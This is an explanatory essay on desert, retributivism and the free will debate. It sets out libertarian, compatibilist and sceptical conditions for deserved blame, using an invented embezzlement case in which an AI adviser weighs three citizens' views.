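# Weighing claims about what people deserve when they disagree about free will

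## Desert and the dispute about free will

In moral philosophy, desert is the condition of deserving something, good or bad. A desert claim holds that someone deserves some treatment because of something they did or are. For example, one might claim that a thief deserves prison or that a student who wrote a fine paper deserves a high grade. People appeal to desert when they argue about wages, prizes and, above all, punishment. Retributivism is the view that punishing wrongdoers is justified because they deserve it.

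Many claims about what someone deserves seem to presuppose that the person acted with free will. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about what free will is and whether anyone has it. This disagreement becomes a practical problem for anyone who must decide on behalf of people who take different sides.

In an invented case, Dana, a bookkeeper, embezzled money from her firm, and her colleague Eli exposed her at some personal sacrifice. An AI adviser must recommend a sanction for Dana and a reward for Eli on behalf of three citizens. Ruth thinks people can deserve punishment or reward only if earlier events did not settle their choices. Omar thinks people can deserve them either way. Ines thinks nobody deserves punishment or reward just for what they did.

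### The parts of a desert claim

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard form of a desert claim as "S deserves M in virtue of B". S is the person, M is the treatment, and B is the desert base, the fact about S that makes them deserve M. In "Dana deserves prison for embezzling", Dana is S, prison is M and the embezzlement is B. People often leave B out, so two people can agree that an employee deserves a raise when one is thinking of her hard work and the other of her family's medical bills.

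The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* adds that a claim may also need to specify the distributor (whoever should provide the treatment), the strength of the desert, and the times involved. "Eli deserves a reward" doesn't specify whether the firm or the state should pay, or how much weight his claim should have if money is short.

Desert also differs from entitlement, which comes from the rules of an actual institution. The same entry describes a grandfather who leaves his whole fortune to a rich and vicious grandchild and nothing to a poor and caring one. The law entitles the rich grandchild to the money, though the poor one may deserve it more. Similarly, Eli would be entitled to a bonus if Dana's firm had promised one to anyone who reported fraud, but he might deserve one even without that promise.

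Some philosophers, including John Rawls, have held that a person can deserve something only because of something they are responsible for. That fits Dana's case well enough. But people also say that diners poisoned by a careless restaurant deserve compensation and that a sick child deserves care, though neither brought the illness about. So the dispute about free will affects only some desert claims. Eli may deserve a reward for exposing Dana, which is something he did, and if the firm sacked him for it, he may also deserve compensation for that wrong. Doubts about free will are a reason to question the reward but not the compensation.

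### Basic desert

Suppose someone says that Dana deserves prison, and a friend asks why. One answer is that prison will deter other bookkeepers. Another is that reasonable people would agree to live under rules that send embezzlers to prison. A third, the only one of these that appeals to basic desert, is simply that she stole and knew that stealing was wrong.

The usual definition of basic desert comes from Derk Pereboom, a philosopher who is sceptical about free will, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) quotes it in full. A person is morally responsible for an action in this sense if the action is hers in such a way that she would deserve blame if she understood that it was wrong, and praise if she understood that it was exemplary. The desert is basic because she would deserve the blame or praise "just because she has performed the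 action" while understanding whether it was right or wrong, rather than because of any good consequences or agreement. McKenna's *Basically Deserved Blame and Its Value* (2019) likewise excludes justifications based on utility or on the reasonableness of a contract with others.

Under Pereboom's clause about understanding, Dana would not deserve blame if she honestly believed that the owner had approved the transfers. In *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, Caruso and Pereboom widen the clause to cover a person who should have known that the act was wrong, so Dana would still deserve blame if she had deliberately avoided finding out.

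Other philosophers have tried to base desert on good consequences. Henry Sidgwick described, without clearly endorsing, a utilitarian reading on which "he deserves a reward" means that rewarding him is expedient, because it will make him and others more likely to do similar services. But punishing someone can be expedient even when he does not deserve it. The *Desert* entry repeats an example of E. F. Carritt's in which hanging an innocent man whom everyone believes guilty would stop a wave of cruel crimes.

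Daniel Dennett and Manuel Vargas defend a subtler, two-level version. A judge who sentences Dana would cite only what she deserves, and would not ask whether her particular sentence does any good. The practice of judging and sentencing people this way would be justified separately, because it deters crime and teaches people to be better moral agents. Caruso and Pereboom classify this as non-basic desert, since the practice would lose its justification if it stopped doing good. The two-level version handles Carritt's case better than the simple view does, because a practice of punishing only the guilty may well have better results than a practice of occasional framing. But the same worry can arise about the practice as a whole, because if an unfair set of rules happened to produce the most good, people would apparently deserve whatever burdens those rules put on them.

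Caruso and Morris (2016), in *Compatibilism and Retributivist Desert Moral Responsibility*, propose a test for whether a person's belief about Dana is a belief in basic desert. They describe an all-knowing judge in an afterlife, where punishment and reward can no longer deter, reform or encourage anybody, and ask whether it would ever be appropriate for that judge to treat people differently, however slightly, because of what they did while alive. Someone who thinks Dana should fare even a little worse than Eli there believes in basic desert. The test adapts an earlier remark by Galen Strawson about eternal torment and eternal bliss. Dropping the eternity improves it, since a person can believe in deserved punishment and find endless punishment monstrous.

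Someone can believe that Dana deserves prison in the basic sense and still oppose sending her there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) treats desert as a strong reason to blame a wrongdoer, but one that other considerations can outweigh, so forgiving her unconditionally might still be best. Ruth could believe that Dana deserves five years but vote for one because Dana has small children. The adviser therefore cannot infer a citizen's view about desert solely from the sentence that citizen would choose.

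### Senses of responsibility that do not involve desert

"Responsible" has several meanings, and Ines, who denies basic desert, can still use most of them. A fallen branch is responsible for the damage to a roof in the sense that it caused the damage. A bookkeeper is responsible for the accounts in the sense that they are her job. The philosopher Bruce Waller, also a sceptic, writes of responsibility as taking charge. A person who agrees to organise a conference takes responsibility for it, but if a snowstorm keeps the speakers away, whether she deserves blame is a separate question. Waller's fellow sceptics would add that she does not deserve blame even if her own laziness ruined the event, because the laziness also came from factors outside her control.

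Two other senses come closer to morality. An action is attributable to a person when it reflects who she is as an agent. Dana's theft may show that she is dishonest, and Eli's report may show that he is brave. Both descriptions can be true even if neither person deserves anything. Caruso and Pereboom give the example of Albert Einstein, who told an interviewer in 1929 that he claimed credit for nothing, since forces beyond his control determined everything. One can agree with him about credit and still call him an exceptionally original thinker.

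A person is answerable for an action when others can properly ask her to justify it. Dana's colleagues can ask why she took the money and whether she thought it was right, and if her answers are poor, they can demand an apology or a change in her conduct. Pereboom defends such demands on the grounds that they can protect people, help them reconcile and improve the wrongdoer morally, none of which requires that she deserve to suffer.

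The dispute is about responsibility in the sense of accountability, because being accountable makes a person a proper target of resentment, indignation and punishment. From here on, "moral responsibility" without a qualifier means being related to an act in a way that makes a person deserve blame or praise for it.

Ines can still support making Dana repay the money, since Caruso and Pereboom argue that the victim's rights and a weaker notion of responsibility are enough to justify compensation. She can also support keeping Dana away from other people's accounts. She objects only to making Dana suffer because Dana deserves it.

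### Determinism and the three views

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix every later event. If it is true, a complete description of the world in 1900, together with the laws, entails that Dana embezzles the money.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* warns against confusing determinism with fatalism or predictability. Fatalism is the belief that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does. Determinism does not imply this, because Dana's deliberation may be among the causes of the theft, and if Dana had deliberated differently, there might have been no theft. Determinism does not imply predictability either. Even if laws fix every step of a system, small differences in its starting conditions can grow so quickly that nobody could forecast its behavior. There is no agreement on whether determinism is true, or on whether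 anyone could find out.

Free will, in this debate, is the control over one's actions that a person needs in order to be morally responsible for them. Philosophers usually say that such an action is "up to" the person, which may mean that she could have done otherwise, that she is the source of what she does, or both. Determinism seems to threaten each of these. If only one future is possible, it is hard to see how Dana could have left the money alone, and if the causes of her choice reach back to before her birth, it is hard to see how she could be its ultimate source. Incompatibilists conclude that determinism would rule out free will and moral responsibility, but they disagree about whether people have free will.

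Libertarians about free will are incompatibilists who think that people have free will, so they also think that earlier events do not determine every choice. They disagree about what else a free choice needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, some say that it needs no cause, some that earlier events cause it without making it inevitable, and some that the agent herself causes it. This position is unrelated to political libertarianism, the view that the state should leave people largely alone.

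Compatibilists hold that people can have free will, and be morally responsible, even if determinism is true. They need not accept determinism themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), some compatibilists argue that people can do otherwise even if determinism is true, while others argue that moral responsibility does not require that ability.

Free will sceptics hold that no one has the free will needed for basic desert. Earlier sceptics mostly argued from determinism. Most present-day sceptics think that chance in human choices would not give people this free will either, so a proof that determinism is false would not change Ines's mind.

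PhilPeople's *Free will* gives the results of a 2020 survey of philosophers. Of the 1,758 respondents, 59% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19% libertarianism and 11% the view that there is no free will. Among the respondents whom the survey compares with those of 2009, each share had changed by less than four percentage points. An adviser therefore cannot expect the experts to settle the matter before Dana's sentence is due.

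### One sentence, two desert conditions

When Ruth and Omar say "Dana deserves prison", both mean it in the basic sense and would give the embezzlement as the desert base. A libertarian and a compatibilist can share this concept of desert. Caruso and Morris quote Randolph Clarke, a libertarian, and Susan Wolf, a compatibilist, who both connect free will with the question of when resentment, blame and similar responses are justified. On Caruso and Morris's account, libertarians and compatibilists disagree about whether a person whose actions are determined can ever deserve such responses in the basic sense.

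Ruth and Omar differ over the desert condition, which is what must be true of a person, on a given view, before a desert claim about them can hold. Omar's condition is roughly that Dana understood what she was doing and acted for her own reasons, free of threats and of any compulsion that took away her control over the decision. Ruth can accept all of that and also require that, until Dana decided, there was a real chance she would decide differently. The simplest libertarian theories likewise take a good compatibilist account and add indeterminism in the right place.

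New information can reveal the difference. If the police found that a blackmailer had forced Dana to take the money, Ruth and Omar would both withdraw the claim, or at least soften it. If physicists and neuroscientists somehow established that earlier events determine every human decision, Omar could still make the same claim, but Ruth's condition for desert would not be met. She would have to give up the claim or change her mind about what it requires.

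The two conditions also differ in how well anyone can check them. A court can look into threats, delusions and what Dana knew, but no audit or psychiatric report will show whether her decision was open until she made it. That openness is a latent variable, a part of Ruth's view of the world that nobody directly observes. If the adviser only counted votes, it would record two identical votes for prison against Ines's one, and miss that Ruth's vote depends on whether Dana's decision was open, while Omar's does not. The same problem arises with Eli. Ruth and Omar both want to reward him because he deserves it, while Ines would reward him, if at all, to encourage others.

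The adviser's questions, in order, are these:

1. What does each citizen's desert claim require to be true of Dana or Eli?
2. What do the citizens believe about free will and responsibility, as opposed to what their labels suggest?
3. Does their wish to punish Dana or reward Eli depend on those beliefs?
4. If a desert condition turns out to be false, what is left of the claim?
5. How sure must the adviser be that the condition holds before it recommends punishment?
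6. How should it combine the three citizens' claims into one recommendation?

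## What each view of free will requires before anyone deserves anything

Ruth requires an open decision and Omar requires an uncompelled one, but neither requirement is precise enough to settle hard cases. For example, it is unclear whether Ruth would excuse Dana if years of small frauds had made the large one inevitable, or whether Omar would excuse her if someone had secretly engineered her character. Philosophers have worked out more precise conditions, mostly in response to counterexamples.

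### What libertarians require

Libertarians require one or both of two kinds of control. The first is the ability to do otherwise, which means Dana could have left the money alone given exactly the same past and laws of nature. The second is being the ultimate source of the theft, which means it depended on something that began with her and that nothing outside her guaranteed. A person could have one kind without the other. If a stray particle in Dana's brain tipped her into stealing, more than one future was possible, but she was hardly the source of the one that happened.

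The consequence argument, which Carl Ginet first developed in 1966, is meant to prove that determinism would take away the ability to do otherwise. It relies on the principle that someone who has no power over a fact also has no power over its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compatibilism illustrates this with a poker game. Jim holds two pairs, and he has no power over whether Sam draws a straight flush or over the rule that a straight flush beats two pairs. So when Sam draws one, Jim has no power over the fact that Sam's hand beats his.

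To apply the principle to Dana, let N(p) mean "p is true, and nobody has any power over whether p is true". Anyone who accepts N(p) and N(if p, then q) may conclude N(q). Let H be the complete state of the world in 1900, L the laws of nature, and E the fact that Dana embezzles the money.

1. N(H and L). Nobody has any power over the state of the world in 1900 or over the laws of nature.
2. N(if H and L, then E). If determinism is true, H and L together entail E, and nobody has any power over what entails what.
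3. Therefore N(E). Nobody, including Dana, has any power over whether she embezzles.

E could stand for any act, so if the argument works, determinism would mean that nobody can ever do anything except what they actually do. That conclusion is about power, so to reach one about desert, Ruth also needs the premise that nobody deserves blame for something they had no power to avoid.

Some compatibilists reject step 1. They agree that Dana cannot change the past, but say that she could have done something such that, if she had done it, the past would have been different. People ordinarily make similar claims. Someone can truthfully say that she would be richer if she were dancing on the French Riviera, meaning that she would have needed more money to get there, not that the dancing would earn it. David Lewis argued similarly about the laws: Dana could not have broken a law of nature, but she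 could have done something such that, if she had done it, one of the actual laws would not have been a law. Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, observe that denying the fixity of either the past or the laws has a theoretical drawback.

Other replies don't claim that Dana had any power over the past or the laws. Michael Slote objected to the principle itself, arguing that people call a fact unavoidable when it has nothing to do with their own agency, as with Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon. Dana's theft resulted from her own deliberation, so the word does not apply to it. Christian List argues that physics could fix one outcome while psychology leaves several open, because many different physical states can underlie the same state of mind. Two people with exactly Dana's beliefs and desires might differ in their atoms, and only one of them might steal. But Dana has no power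 over the laws that connect atoms to states of mind, and if the same state of mind could have led her to steal or not, her stealing looks like luck.

These replies show that the argument depends on a demanding reading of "power". But a flaw in the argument would not by itself prove that people can do otherwise when their actions are determined. Compatibilists who believe people have this ability still have to explain what it consists in.

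### Where the indeterminism has to be

Robert Kane's theory is the most discussed account of how libertarian control would work in practice. Kane says that a free act is one for which the agent is ultimately responsible. She is ultimately responsible for an act if nothing determined it, or if its determining cause was, or partly resulted from, an earlier undetermined act for which she was ultimately responsible. Kane calls the undetermined acts that start such chains self-forming actions.

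On this account, Dana could deserve blame for embezzling even if years of padding her expenses had given her a character that made the theft inevitable, as long as some of the earlier choices that shaped her character were undetermined. This condition is weaker than the one Ruth has stated so far, so the adviser should ask Ruth which one she means.

A self-forming action typically involves a conflict. Dana believes she ought to leave the money alone, but she also wants it. She makes an effort of will to resist, and Kane supposes that the strength of this effort is indeterminate, much as a particle can lack an exact position and momentum. The outcome is therefore undetermined. Whichever way she chooses, she acts without coercion and for her own reason, and she could have chosen the other way for a different reason.

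Other libertarians say that Dana herself causes her decision. On agent-causal theories, which go back at least to George Berkeley and Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century, the cause is a lasting thing, the person, not just an event such as her wanting the money. Earlier events do not determine that she causes it. Randolph Clarke has proposed that her reasons can also be causes, as long as they only make the decision more or less probable. His version makes it easier to say that she stole because she wanted the money.

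Kane's theory is often classed as event-causal, which means that only events such as desires and efforts cause decisions, without making them inevitable. Kane now rejects that label, and *Making Sense of a Free Will that is Incompatible with Determinism* (Kane 2021) presents his view as a fourth way, distinct from event-causal, agent-causal and non-causal theories.

### The luck objection

If Dana's decision was undetermined, there is a possible world that matches the actual one in every detail up to the moment of choice, but in which she leaves the money alone. Nothing about Dana before that moment accounts for the difference. It therefore seems to be luck that she became a thief, and people don't deserve punishment for bad luck. Peter van Inwagen made the point by imagining that God repeatedly rolls history back to shortly before an undetermined choice and lets it run again. Dana would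 sometimes steal and sometimes not, even though she was the same before each choice.

Pereboom's version is called the disappearing agent objection, which Gregg Caruso sets out in *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, a chapter-by-chapter summary of Pereboom's 2014 book. Suppose Dana's moral and selfish motives are equally strong, so that everything leading up to her decision gives theft a probability of about 50%. If only events can be causes, then "nothing settles whether the decision will occur". Dana therefore doesn't settle it, so she lacks the control that desert requires.

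Christopher Franklin replies that Dana's reasons do account for her choice. Her desire for money made the theft more likely and helped to cause it. If she had refrained, her desire to act rightly would have accounted for that. This sensibly explains either outcome after the fact, but Pereboom was asking what settled which one would occur.

Kane replies that Dana was trying to do what she did. He compares her to a man who strikes a glass tabletop to break it. The man can be responsible for breaking the glass even if it was undetermined whether it would shatter. The comparison fits directly if Dana tried to resist and succeeded. To cover the case in which she gives in, Kane proposes that she makes two efforts at once, one towards each choice, so that she succeeds in one of them either way. Critics object that trying to make two incompatible choices at once is not rational. They also point out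 that the man is responsible for the broken glass only because he struck it freely, so Kane must explain what makes Dana's efforts free. Kane says that earlier free choices influence such efforts, but no free choices come before a person's first efforts.

Alfred Mele has a more modest answer to the problem of first choices. A small boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy surely deserves a little credit, even if there was a chance until the last moment that he would snatch it. His choices gradually change how likely he is to behave well later, and his responsibility grows with them. This makes the luck in any one childhood decision less troubling but doesn't remove it, and an adult's desert would still have to build up from many such decisions.

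Agent-causal theories have the most direct reply to the luck objection. If Dana herself causes the decision, then whether she steals or refrains depends on how she exercises her free will, not on luck. Pereboom accepts that agent causation would provide the control that desert requires, but he doubts that it exists. Suppose that physics gives the bodily movements in some class of actions a probability of 0.32. Over a large number of cases, people would have to choose those actions about 32% of the time. He argues that if people, rather than physics, settled what they did, so close a match would be an incredible coincidence. Clarke disputes this argument's assumption that agent causes could not be subject to laws of nature.

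We don't know whether any libertarian condition is ever met. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incompatibilist theories, quantum mechanics has both deterministic and indeterministic interpretations, and nobody has shown which is right. Indeterminism somewhere in physics would not be enough, because a libertarian needs it in the brain, at or before the moment of decision. What we know about the brain gives little evidence either way.

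The libertarian condition has three parts. First, Dana must have known what she was doing and acted without coercion, which is the only part a court can examine. Second, her decision, or earlier decisions that shaped her, must have been undetermined. Third, she must have settled those undetermined decisions herself.

### What compatibilists require

Thomas Hobbes and David Hume held that a person acts freely when nothing stops her from doing what she wants. Later compatibilists in this tradition analysed "she could have done otherwise" as "she would have done otherwise if she had wanted to", which can be true even if determinism is true. The analysis gives the wrong answer for Danielle, an invented girl whose psychological condition makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have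 picked up the blond one if she had wanted to, so the analysis implies that she could have. But that seems wrong, because she was unable to want to.

Some recent compatibilists, including Kadri Vihvelin, repair the analysis by looking at what underlies a person's abilities. They hold fixed whatever in Dana's make-up gives her the capacity to resist temptation, vary the circumstances, and ask whether she resists often enough. Danielle fails the corresponding test for blond dogs. Dana may well pass her own test even if determinism is true.

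In 1969 Harry Frankfurt argued that desert does not depend on the ability to do otherwise. In one version of his example, Jones has decided to shoot Smith. Black also wants Smith dead, and has secretly arranged to take control of Jones if Jones shows any sign of backing out. Jones never wavers, so Black does nothing, and Jones shoots Smith for his own reasons. Because of Black, Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, but he seems just as blameworthy as he would if Black had no such plan.

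Kane and others replied with a dilemma. Black needs some advance sign of what Jones will do. If the sign guarantees the choice, anyone who uses the story is already assuming that something determines it, and no libertarian will agree that Jones is to blame. If it does not guarantee the choice, Jones could still have chosen otherwise.

Pereboom designed a case to escape this. Joe is thinking of claiming an illegal tax deduction. Only moral reasons could stop him, and only if he first attended to them properly, which he is free to do at any time. If he did, a device in his brain would make him cheat. He never does, so the device stays idle and he cheats on his own. Nothing ever determines his decision. He did have an alternative, which was to think harder about morality, but he had no idea that this would free him from blame. He still seems blameworthy. If that is right, the ability to do otherwise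 does not explain blame. But this alone does not help Omar much, because Ruth can still demand that Dana be the ultimate source of what she did. Pereboom himself is an incompatibilist of that kind.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known condition for desert that doesn't require the ability to do otherwise. They distinguish regulative control, which a person has if she can both do a thing and refrain from it, from guidance control, which depends on how she actually came to do it. On their view, desert requires only guidance control, which Jones has because he acted on his own reasoning.

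The test for guidance control is whether the process that actually produced the act responds to reasons. With Black present, Jones would shoot Smith whatever reasons anyone gave him, so Fischer and Ravizza leave Black out and test the process rather than Jones as a whole. They ask whether the thinking that led Jones to shoot would have led him to hold back in a reasonable range of cases where he had good reason to. If so, his act came from a process that responds to reasons, even if that process was fully determined in the actual circumstances.

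For Dana, the test is whether she would have left the money alone if, say, the firm had announced an audit for the following week. She would fail if she had been stealing under a compulsion that no such news could have stopped. The adviser can look for evidence on this, such as forged invoices and careful timing. These suggest that she was weighing the risk of being caught, though they are better evidence that she responded to reasons of self-interest than that she responded to moral ones.

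On Frankfurt's own theory, someone acts of her own free will when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. People have desires about their desires, as when a dieter wishes that she wanted cake less. So an addict who embraces her craving takes the drug freely, while an addict who hates it does not. Frankfurt's condition does not depend on how the person came to be that way, but Fischer and Ravizza's does, since they also require that she came to take responsibility for her own dispositions. This difference matters when someone has tampered with a person's character.

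In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson explained responsibility through what he called reactive attitudes, such as the resentment people feel when someone wrongs them, the indignation they feel on behalf of others, and the guilt they feel about their own wrongs. On his view, to hold Dana responsible is to be disposed to feel such things towards her. These attitudes respond to ill will, so an excuse works by showing that there was none. If Dana transferred the money by mistake, her colleagues have nothing to resent. Determinism is not an excuse of this kind, because someone whose actions are determined can still bear ill will. Strawson added that reactive attitudes are so deeply part of human relationships that giving them up is practically inconceivable.

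The point about excuses gives Omar a usable condition, namely that the theft expressed ill will or a culpable motive. The point about giving up the attitudes supports desert less strongly. People may be unable to stop resenting Dana, but that would not prove she deserves it.

Some compatibilists set different conditions for praise and blame. Susan Wolf holds that people deserve blame only if they could have done otherwise, but can deserve praise even if they could not. If Eli was so decent that he was psychologically incapable of covering up the fraud, then on Wolf's view he deserves no less praise for reporting it.

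### The four-case argument

Sceptics think no compatibilist condition is enough. Pereboom's main argument for this uses four cases that move by small steps from clear manipulation to ordinary life. In each case, Professor Plum decides to kill White for personal advantage, and his decision meets every leading compatibilist condition. It fits his character, and no irresistible desire drives it. He wants to have the desire that moves him. His deliberation responds to reasons, and he can generally grasp moral reasons and act on them when selfish ones are weak.

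1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to think about White. This makes his reasoning so selfish that he is certain to decide to kill White, which he would not have done otherwise.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life, so that in his present circumstances his reasoning is certain to lead to the same decision.
3. Plum's community trained him to reason selfishly before he was able to resist or change the training, and in these circumstances the result is again certain.
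4. Plum grew up in normal circumstances in a universe where determinism is true, and the past and the laws of nature make his decision certain.

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not morally responsible in case 1. He then argues that no difference between neighbouring cases could make Plum responsible in one but not in the other. For example, it would be arbitrary to let the number of years between the programming and the murder determine whether Plum is responsible. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in case 4 either. According to Pereboom, the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision.

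Michael McKenna sorted the replies into two kinds. A soft-line reply accepts that Plum is not responsible in some of the cases and looks for a difference that makes him responsible in others. The obvious difference is that other people direct Plum in the early cases and nobody does in case 4. But Pereboom can replace the neuroscientists with a machine that formed by chance, and Plum seems no more responsible. Similarly, if a critic says that Plum lacked some ability or the right kind of history, a defender of the argument can often rewrite the case so that he has it. A soft-line reply can withstand such revisions only if it identifies something that people whose actions are causally determined can have but manipulated people never could.

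A hard-line reply accepts that the cases are alike but denies that Plum clearly lacks responsibility in any of them. McKenna starts with case 4, where Plum is an ordinary determined person. He says a fair-minded person who hasn't yet heard the argument should think it unclear whether this Plum is responsible. If no relevant difference separates the cases, it is equally unclear in case 1. Pereboom answers that the right initial attitude to case 4 is to keep inquiring. An inquirer should be willing to learn from case 1, which may persuade them that determined people are not responsible.

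McKenna is right that an argument from similarity can run in either direction. The direction a reader should choose depends on whether they are more confident that Plum is innocent in case 1 or that ordinary people are responsible even if determinism is true. How non-philosophers react to determinism is a separate, empirical question. The argument does show that Omar, as a compatibilist, must either name a difference between the cases that remains after Pereboom's revisions or accept that a person can deserve punishment for a decision that somebody else programmed.

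Pereboom's four cases are not an argument against libertarianism, since libertarians already agree that Plum is not responsible if his actions are determined. To reject libertarianism as well, Pereboom needs both the disappearing agent objection and the argument from physics against agent causation. If either fails, some form of libertarianism remains possible, even if the four cases rule out compatibilism.

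### The regress argument

Galen Strawson's argument does not depend on whether determinism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on scepticism about moral responsibility gives it in ten steps, which come down to these:

1. When Dana acts for a reason, what she does follows from how she is mentally, including her values and preferences.
2. So to be truly responsible for what she does, she must be truly responsible for how she is mentally, at least in some respects.
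3. To be truly responsible for that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way, and succeeded.
4. But she could make such a choice only in the light of values and preferences that she already had.
5. To be truly responsible for the choice, she must also have chosen those earlier values and preferences, in the light of still earlier ones, and so on without end.
6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

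Strawson does not deny that people change themselves. Dana might have gone to a debt counsellor and learned to resist temptation. But whether she was willing to go, and whether she succeeded if she went, would have depended on what she was already like, and ultimately on her genes and early experience.

Most critics reject step 2. Mele and Clarke suggest that an act can be up to a person even if what she is like is not up to her. Michael Istvan, defending Strawson, finds it hard to believe that Dana could be responsible for an act if nothing that contributed to it was up to her. Critics have also questioned Strawson's idea of true responsibility, the kind that could make it just to punish people with eternal torment. Perhaps nobody has that kind, but a few months in prison might require much less, and then the regress would not apply to the sentence the citizens are arguing about. This is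 the argument's weak point in their dispute, because basic desert need not be desert of anything extreme. To apply the argument to Dana's sentence, Ines would have to show that deserving even a small amount of harm requires complete self-creation.

Neil Levy's argument from luck does not assume that people must create themselves to deserve anything. He distinguishes luck in a person's traits and upbringing from luck around the time of the act, such as her mood or what happens to cross her mind. Some compatibilists say that people gradually take responsibility for the traits they started with. Levy replies that the choices through which they do this express those same traits or depend on luck at the time, and that further luck cannot undo the effects of the earlier luck.

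### What sceptics put in place of desert

Pereboom builds a practice of blame around demands for justification, with the same three aims: protection, reconciliation and moral improvement. He models it on a conversation in which someone asks Dana why she took the money. She offers an excuse, a justification or an apology, and the exchange may continue until her colleagues are ready to trust her again. The purpose is for her to recognise a bad disposition in herself and see reason to get rid of it. This too requires responsiveness to reasons, because Dana has to be able to take in what others tell her. Omar thinks this ability is part of what makes her deserve blame, whereas Pereboom thinks it makes her someone whom blame can help to change.

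Praise has matching aims. Colleagues can praise Eli to encourage the honesty that led him to report the fraud. Encouraging that honesty also protects the firm in future.

People who feel resentment or indignation assume that its target deserves it, so Pereboom would replace these emotions with disappointment, sorrow and concern for the wrongdoer. He does not expect people to manage this in the first hours after a friend betrays them, but he thinks they can do it on reflection and can at least refuse to treat their anger as a reason to harm anyone.

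Pereboom compares detaining dangerous offenders to quarantine. A person who carries a deadly infection may have done nothing to deserve confinement, but others have a right to protect themselves by confining her. The same right could justify detaining a violent offender even if nobody deserves punishment. Officials may not treat a carrier more harshly than the danger requires, and they owe her care and a cure if there is one. By the same reasoning, the state must use the least harmful restraint that gives adequate protection, try to rehabilitate the people it detains, and make their lives no worse than safety requires. Pereboom thinks this rules out the death penalty and confinement in most prisons as they now are.

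Caruso extends the quarantine analogy to public health. Health authorities isolate patients but also try to prevent epidemics, and he argues that the state should likewise put most of its effort into addressing the social causes of crime, including injustice.

The model is mild when applied to Dana. Keeping her away from other people's accounts would probably remove the danger. If she were very unlikely to offend again, even that might be more than the analogy allows, and the hope of deterring other bookkeepers would not by itself justify locking her up. The model is harder to defend when it is applied to dangerous people who have not yet done anything. Pereboom and Caruso say that it protects the innocent because they pose no direct threat. That rules out framing someone to calm the public. But health officials quarantine carriers before they infect anyone, so the analogy seems to allow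 the state to detain people it can reliably identify as dangerous, even if they have committed no crime. A retributivist can simply object that they do not deserve it.

### How far philosophers agree

*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. In this survey, the latest from PhilPapers, compatibilism received 59%, libertarianism 19% and the denial of free will 11%. According to PhilPeople, 4.6% of those who responded to the question on free will were undecided.

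Among faculty at comparable departments, compatibilism has gained a little since 2009, and the other two views have each lost a little. This narrower comparison also leaves out people who endorsed a combination of views.

The survey question was about free will, not desert, so the combined 78% of compatibilists and libertarians can't be read as the share of philosophers who think wrongdoers can deserve punishment in the basic sense. Some compatibilists, including Dennett, defend only a kind of desert that depends on the good effects of the practice. The survey does show that informed people have not converged on any of the three views, so the adviser has reason not to treat Ruth's condition, Omar's condition or Ines's scepticism as a simple error.

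### Dana in four variants

Four versions of Dana's case show what the conditions imply. In the ordinary version, nobody threatened or deceived her, and nobody knows whether anything determined her decision. In the coerced version, a blackmailer threatened to hurt her child unless she took the money. In the manipulated version, scientists programmed her at birth, as in Plum's second case, so that every choice leading to the theft was inevitable. In the last version, her upbringing was normal, but determinism is true and natural causes made the theft inevitable. The table shows whether she deserves blame in the basic sense, and its last row shows what a sceptic might do instead.

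| View | Ordinary | Coerced | Manipulated from birth | Determined by natural causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | Yes, if she settled an undetermined choice, then or earlier | No, or less | No | No |
| Compatibilist who considers only her present psychology | Yes | No, or less | Yes | Yes |
| Compatibilist who also considers her history | Yes | No, or less | Disputed | Yes |
| Sceptic | No | No | No | No |
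| What a sceptic might do | Have her repay the money and keep her away from accounts | Protect her child and stop the blackmailer | Treat her as in the ordinary case and stop the scientists | Treat her as in the ordinary case |

Ruth and Omar agree that coercion excuses Dana, but responsiveness to reasons does not explain why, because the coerced Dana responded to a very good reason, the danger to her child. The excuse has to come from another part of the condition. Kane requires that a self-forming choice not result from coercion, and on P. F. Strawson's account a mother who steals to protect her child shows no ill will towards the firm. The more serious the threat, the more it excuses her. If the blackmailer had only threatened to reveal an embarrassing secret, Ruth and Omar might still blame her a good deal.

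Compatibilists disagree about whether someone manipulated from birth deserves blame. On Frankfurt's theory, the programmed Dana deserves blame if she wanted to be moved by the desire that moved her. A compatibilist who cares about history could excuse her because of the programming, or could say that she had decades to take responsibility for her character, as everyone must do with traits they never chose. The adviser would have to ask Omar which view he holds, although no real defendant is likely to raise the question.

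Ruth and Omar disagree most clearly about natural causes. No court can tell the version with natural causes from the ordinary one, so in an actual trial Ruth and Omar would still ask for the same evidence and accept the same excuses.

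## Finding out what people believe about free will and responsibility

Philosophers have worked out conditions that Ruth and Omar might require for free will or responsibility, but the adviser can't tell from these which ones they actually require. Few people have a worked-out theory of free will, and people can mean different things by the term. To find out what people believe, researchers mostly either ask how strongly they agree with general statements, or describe a world in which determinism is true and ask whether someone in it acts freely or deserves blame.

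### Agreement scales

In *The free will inventory*, Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues (2014) describe how they built one of the standard scales. Four groups of American adults, 1,163 people in all, rated lists of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). After each round, the team used factor analysis, a statistical method that shows which statements people tend to answer alike, to decide what to keep, drop or reword. The first part of the finished inventory has five statements each on free will, determinism and dualism, which is roughly the view that people have a non-physical mind or soul. One of the free will statements is "People always have the ability to do otherwise". The second part has 14 statements about how free will relates to determinism, souls, responsibility and punishment.

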